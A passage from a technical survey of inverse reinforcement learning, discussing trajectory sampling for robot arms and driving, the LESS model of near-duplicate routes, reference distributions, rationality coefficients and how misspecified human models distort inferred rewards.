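Rawat and Rust credit guided cost learning with scaling maximum-entropy IRL to continuous, high-dimensional problems. Its poor results on the roundabout data don't contradict this. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small for deep learning and that noise in the recordings may have worsened the results. With only 80 or 150 examples, hand-made features gave the other methods a large advantage.

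### Graphs for several peaks

A robot in a new scene has no demonstration around which to build a quadratic approximation. In *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues therefore had the robot choose a route on a graph, then used a quadratic model to smooth the movement along that route. The graph had 210,000 arm positions, each connected to its 15 nearest neighbours. It depended only on the start and goal, so a robot could build a graph for a scene with no demonstrations. On unseen test scenes, the arm succeeded in 90% of attempts to approach an object from the right and 88% from the left, but in only 66% of attempts to carry a can without tilting it. Without the quadratic smoothing, the success rate for carrying the can was 45%.

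The 2015 version by Byravan and colleagues replaced the quadratic model with a general optimiser. In one task, the arm had to approach an object from a specified side but started on the other, so it could not avoid spending some time on the wrong side. In another, the arm carried a cup without passing over electronics such as a laptop.

| Method | Path on the wrong side | Path above electronics |
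|---|---|---|
| Human | 33% | 2.1% |
| Planner that only avoids obstacles | 57% | 17.3% |
| Best graph path, without smoothing | 45% | 11.1% |
| Smoothing from the best graph path | 29% | 4.3% |
| Smoothing from random paths | 27% | 3.1% |
| Smoothing from sampled graph paths | 25% | 1.2% |

Starting from several paths sampled from the graph gave the best results, but random starting paths came close. The graph therefore seems to have mattered more for learning the reward than for planning with it.

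Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn the reward without a graph by matching the demonstrations' features to those of locally optimised trajectories. The fitting failed to converge, even when it started from the reward that the graph method had learned. They expect similar trouble with Levine and Koltun's method, but this experiment did not test it. The method that failed is closer to Kuderer and colleagues' because it optimises trajectories again at every update, and a small change in the weights can make the planner switch routes. Levine and Koltun's quadratic method avoids these switches because it always expands the reward around the recorded movement.

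The graph's points are too sparse to represent small changes in tilt, which may explain the weaker results with the can. The number of points needed to keep the same density grows exponentially with the number of joints, and the robot has to build a new graph for each task.

### Which estimates researchers use

Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, applied a similar idea at Volkswagen. Their planner already generated about 4,000 possible trajectories in each planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, so they used the sum over those trajectories as Z. Starting from random weights, learning reduced the average distance between the planner's choice and a human drive by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves. Starting from expert-tuned weights, the reductions were 22% and 4%. The tests included no other moving traffic. The planner discards low-reward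 options as it searches, so the sample depends on the weights used to generate it, and the sum does not correct for this.

A second comparison on driving data also favoured sampling. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) tested several methods on recordings from Massachusetts and on NGSIM, a collection of American traffic recordings. Its sampler uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a trajectory towards higher reward while adding random noise. Sampling produced smaller errors than optimising a single trajectory. The quadratic method performed poorly on both datasets, which the paper attributes to a cost function too complex for the approximation to represent accurately enough. As in the roundabout study, the researchers were comparing the quadratic method with one of their own.

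Recent papers on driving and robotics still use sampled trajectories. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates simulated traffic with different driving styles, fits a linear reward and estimates Z from a limited number of trajectories that start in the same state as the human drive. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on guided cost learning and uses importance sampling with samples from a control policy. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) tries to reduce the number of samples by adjusting how much each observed trajectory contributes to Z, so that some can be left out.

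## People guiding a robot arm and the fit of the exponential model to human behaviour

A better sampler or a more accurate integral improves the estimate of Z, but even the exact Z normalises the wrong distribution if people don't choose trajectories in proportion to exp(reward). In *LESS is More* (2020), Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue that the exponential model mispredicts people's choices when some of the available trajectories are similar. They proposed an alternative and tested it on people choosing routes on a screen and people guiding a robot arm by hand.

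### Near-copies of a route

Suppose a person can guide a cup past a laptop on the left or on the right, and both routes have the same reward. The exponential model gives each a probability of ½. Adding a second route on the right, one centimetre from the first and with the same reward, gives each route a probability of ⅓, so the probability of going right rises to ⅔. But the person's preferences have not changed, and a nearly identical route gives them little reason to go right more often. In Bobu and colleagues' example, adding two copies of the route on the right cuts the probability of going left from ½ to ¼.

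The exponential model is a form of Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology that makes the probability of an option its desirability divided by the total desirability of all options. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that, under this rule, adding a duplicate of one option wrongly lowers the probability of the others. The rule therefore works better for a few distinct options than for trajectories, which vary continuously and nearly always have near-copies. Some trajectories have far fewer near-copies than others, because a path that squeezes between two obstacles or takes a joint close to its limit has little room for variation.

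Bobu and colleagues' model, called LESS, divides the exponential by a measure of how crowded the trajectory's surroundings are:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / ∫ s(τ, τ′) dτ′

The similarity s is a bell curve in the distance between the two trajectories' features:

s(τ, τ′) = exp(−‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

In the laptop example, suppose each route has a similarity of 1 to itself, the two right-hand routes have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the left route has a similarity of 0 to both. The denominator is then 1 for the left route and 1.8 for each right-hand route, so the probability of going left is 1/(1 + 2/1.8) = 0.47. This probability would be ½ if the right-hand routes were identical and ⅓, as in the exponential model, if they were completely dissimilar.

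The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose it by maximising the summed log similarity over a sample of trajectories. Their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself. That term grows without limit as σ shrinks, so a working version must leave it out.

### A choice between left and right

To compare the two models, Bobu and colleagues needed to know how much people liked each route independently of its near-copies. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle, two equally short routes around it, and a poor route through it that served as the attention check. The other group saw the same grid with two more routes of the same short length on the right.

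In the first group, 47.5% went left. Given that preference, the exponential model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts 47.5% again if the three routes on the right count as perfect copies. In fact, 15 of the 37 people in the second group (41%) went left. This share differed significantly from the exponential prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

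This test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. When the sampling error of both groups is included, the exponential prediction is about 1.8 standard errors from the result, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The study therefore favours LESS, but not conclusively. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three routes on the right to the other two.

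### Twelve people and a seven-joint arm

Near-copies also affect what an observer infers from a demonstration. If many trajectories have nearly the same features as the recorded one, the exponential model divides the probability among them and learns little from the recording. It learns a lot from a recording with few near-copies. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations each from the exponential model and LESS, each model recovered the true reward better from its own demonstrations. The advantage of LESS for inference therefore depends on people behaving as it assumes.

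Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint JACO arm while it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. The researchers inferred weights from each demonstration ten times, each time with a different random set of trajectories in the denominator, and measured how much the ten results varied. They repeated this with sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories.

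In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the exponential model with 10, 30 and 100 trajectories (p < 0.001 for each), but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. The table task showed the same trend. In the task about the person's body, the methods differed only at 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the exponential model was more consistent. They attribute this to its tendency to follow the few demonstrations in sparse regions, which makes its answers stable whether or not those demonstrations are typical.

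This experiment is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the route study. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. LESS's advantage also vanished with more samples, which suggests that LESS was mostly compensating for a poor estimate of Z.

### Coordinates and reference distributions

With continuous actions, the exponential model's predictions depend on the coordinates used to describe the alternatives. Suppose a person tries to move a cup in a straight line, and the reward is −θr, where r is the cup's distance from the line at the halfway point. If one describes the cup's position there by its distance and direction from the line, all distances are equally likely before the reward is applied, and the average distance is 1/θ. If one uses horizontal and vertical offsets instead, larger distances are more likely before the reward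 is applied, because the positions at distance r form a ring with circumference 2πr. The average distance is then 2/θ.

If the recorded average is 5 centimetres, the inferred weight is 0.2 per centimetre in the first description and 0.4 in the second. If the reward also has a penalty on the duration of the movement, which the choice of description doesn't affect, the person appears to care twice as much about distance relative to time in the second description as in the first.

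Osa and colleagues explain where the dependence comes from. Maximising entropy is the same as staying as close as possible to a prior distribution over trajectories, but only if that prior is uniform, and a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. The general form is

p(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))

where q is the *reference distribution*. Snoswell and colleagues show that relative entropy IRL and maximum-entropy IRL are the same model with different choices of q. In relative entropy IRL, q also includes a baseline policy. LESS fits this form too, with q equal to one over the crowding term. Its q depends on the units of the features, since measuring one distance in centimetres instead of metres makes that feature dominate the similarity.

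Jaynes's rule does not supply q, so the modeller has to choose it on other grounds. The choice matters less for people who act consistently, because q hardly varies over the narrow range of their actions. For the driver who accelerated at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, the exact weights were 6.25 and 2.08. If acceleration grows with the square of the pedal's position and the model treats the pedal's position as the action, the weights become 6.43 and 2.03, a change of about 3%.

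### Fixing the rationality coefficient

With a rationality coefficient β, the model is P(τ) ∝ exp(βR(τ)). At β = 0, people choose at random. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes the other extreme, in which β grows without limit and a demonstration implies that no alternative was better. Researchers often set β by hand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which trains a maximum-entropy model on a JACO arm, simulates demonstrators with a coefficient of 80 for each feature they care about and zero for the rest.

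A wrong β is harmless if the weights can take any size, since it only rescales them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled weights must stay within the range the observer allows. A robot that chooses from a short list of candidate rewards can't rescale them to make up for a wrong β. Suppose that under one candidate the person wants to avoid the laptop, which makes the left route one unit better, and under the other the person doesn't care. If the person goes right once, the odds of indifference over avoidance are multiplied by 1.9 at β = 1 and by about 240 million at β = 20. At β = 20, a single slip therefore outweighs any reasonable amount of earlier evidence.

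No value of β can account for a systematic error. Suppose a person wants to carry the cup 10 centimetres above the table, but the weight of the arm pulls it down to an average of 7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-fitting quadratic reward peaks at 7. More recordings make the observer more certain of the wrong height, and lowering β only widens the prediction around 7.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each judgement. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers a reward from people's choices between two outputs of an AI model. Judgements that are likely to be biased get a lower β, so they count for less. This helps if other judgements are more reliable, but it would not help with the cup, because every recording has the same bias.

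### Estimating the coefficient while people move

A robot can also estimate β from what the person has just done. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) gives each value of β a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, as Sadigh and colleagues did for types of driver.

Suppose a pedestrian can walk straight to a goal or turn aside, and going straight is worth one unit more. The robot assigns a probability of 99.9% to β = 20 and 0.1% to β = 0.1. The probability of turning aside is about two in a billion at β = 20 and 0.475 at β = 0.1. If the pedestrian turns aside once, the robot shifts nearly all its probability to β = 0.1. It then gives both directions almost the same probability and keeps clear of both.

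Bajcsy demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying near people. With β fixed at 20, the model made confident but wrong predictions, which led to a collision. With β inferred during the flight, the predictions spread out whenever the person did something the model could not explain, and the quadcopter avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. A permanently low β was also safe in her examples, but it made the quadcopter take large detours.

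In one test, the pedestrian was walking around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. This was sensible, so the low β reflected a failure of the robot's model rather than any irrationality in her behaviour. The method makes the robot more cautious but doesn't help it work out what she wants. Bajcsy also describes a stricter safeguard, in which the robot uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions and protects itself against all the others.

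### How much a wrong model distorts the reward

Learning the behaviour model and the reward from the same recordings does not work in general. If β and all the weights change sign, every probability stays the same. A person who keeps the cup away from the laptop therefore looks the same as one who wants it above the laptop but reliably does the opposite. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot in general infer both at once. The paper instead trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, which requires examples where the reward is already known.

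In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct weights. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's. They first show that, for any set of recorded continuous actions and any positive divergence, however small, they can construct a hypothetical person whose true weights are far from the inferred ones.

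Their construction adds a narrow spike to the person's probability density at the recorded actions. In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and the person's true weight is close to 0, so low actions earn more. But the density is a billion times too high in a tiny interval around 1. An observer who sees a single action at 1 infers a weight close to 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, however, the person acts inside it only about three times in ten thousand. The recorded action has the highest density, but almost all recordings would show a different action. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

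Their second result bounds the error if the log-likelihood is strongly concave in the weights, meaning that its downward curvature is at least some positive number c. With plenty of data, a short argument shows why. The average log-likelihood peaks at the fitted weights θ̂, so at the true weights θ it is lower by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². The drop cannot exceed the divergence D between the person and the model at the true weights, because no model predicts a person better than that person's actual probabilities do. Therefore

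‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ 2D/c

For the maximum-entropy model, c is the smallest variance of any feature, or any equally scaled combination of features, under the weights the observer considers. In the commuting example with three routes, c is 0.42 if the weight on delay lies between 0 and 1. A divergence of 0.01 then shifts the weight by at most 0.22. If the observer allows weights up to 3, almost all commuters with weights near 3 take the fastest route, so c falls to 0.054 and the bound rises to 0.61. If two features always change together, as some did in the Pittsburgh taxi study, c is zero and there is no bound.

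Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions or who care too little about the future. These bounds are very loose. In their grid-world experiments, with five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the first bound is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about outcomes. It guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only if that error is below about one in a million.

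The experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds and a simulated lunar lander, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the divergence, both for these biases and for a simulated pilot who was still learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lander game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of a policy that imitated these players into the assumed policy, the inferred landing site became more accurate. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, so none tested whether a biased person's trade-offs between features are inferred correctly.

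### Weights that are close and rewards that agree

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they define a small error differently. They object that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether they favour the same behaviour. Multiplying all the weights by 100 changes them greatly but leaves the ranking of any two policies the same. A weight of 0.01 on delay and one of −0.01 are almost equal but rank every pair of routes in the opposite order.

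Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same way. By this measure, no behaviour model that responds continuously to the reward can guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly off, unless one restricts the possible rewards. In the commuting example, 33.7% of commuters take the fastest route with a weight of 0.01, and 33.0% do with a weight of −0.01, so a tiny error in those shares is enough to reverse the inferred preference. This is a problem for people whose behaviour barely reflects their reward, but it applies less to someone who keeps a mug away from a laptop on every attempt.

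Skalse and Abate also find no guarantee when the observer is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future. Let Φ be any function of the state, s the current state and s′ the next one. Adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step does not affect someone with a discount factor of 0.99, because the additions cancel over time. For someone with a factor of 0.98, 0.01Φ(s′) remains at each step. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, reaching that state earns an extra 10. The observer cannot detect such an addition and may infer a very different reward. A similar result holds when the observer is slightly wrong about the dynamics, which is more relevant to robot arms and cars.

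These worst cases require rewards that can contain arbitrarily large hidden terms. Limiting the reward to a few features with bounded weights may exclude them, and Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but the true reward must then fit within those limits. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a positive result for a model that learns from comparisons between trajectories described by features. In that model, error in the dynamics adds an explicit term to the reward error, alongside the usual sampling error.

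In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had earlier examined whether the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies correctly. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. They show that this model gets the best policies right if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. The maximum-entropy model has no such general guarantee because it counts every continuation, which is the near-copy problem again. If one action leads to a single outcome worth 1 and another leads to a choice of four outcomes worth 0, the actions have weights e and 4, so the model predicts that people will take the worse action about 60% of the time. Both models recover the right ranking of policies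 when only β is wrong.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out what to do. It obtains general guarantees if they choose as the Boltzmann model assumes, with errors that depend on how often they visit each state. Knowing only that they eventually stop making serious mistakes is not enough, because their behaviour may then reveal little about how they rank the inferior options. The paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, so the model is an odd description of limited human reasoning.

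### Predicting people without knowing their preferences

Many uses of IRL do not require knowing people's true preferences. Skalse and Abate criticise attempts to use it to find out what people want, but accept that for imitation the inferred reward only has to improve the imitation. Rawat and Rust trace both aims back to Ng and Russell, who valued a reward function partly because it describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does. Rawat and Rust also cite the success of IRL in predicting trajectories for self-driving cars.

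The maximum-entropy model has advantages for prediction. Arora and Doshi defend it because it assumes as little as possible beyond the observed averages. It is easy to fit when Z is tractable, and it reproduces those averages even if people's choices do not follow an exponential distribution. More realistic models of human error require information that a robot may not have, such as what a person believes or which alternatives seem similar to them.

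A model that matches the observed averages can still predict poorly when the options change. Suppose the exponential model is given a feature for going left and fitted to Bobu and colleagues' second group. The feature's weight is then 0.72, which reproduces the observed 41% exactly. When the two extra routes on the right are removed, the same weight predicts that 67% of people will go left, but 47.5% of the group that saw that layout did.
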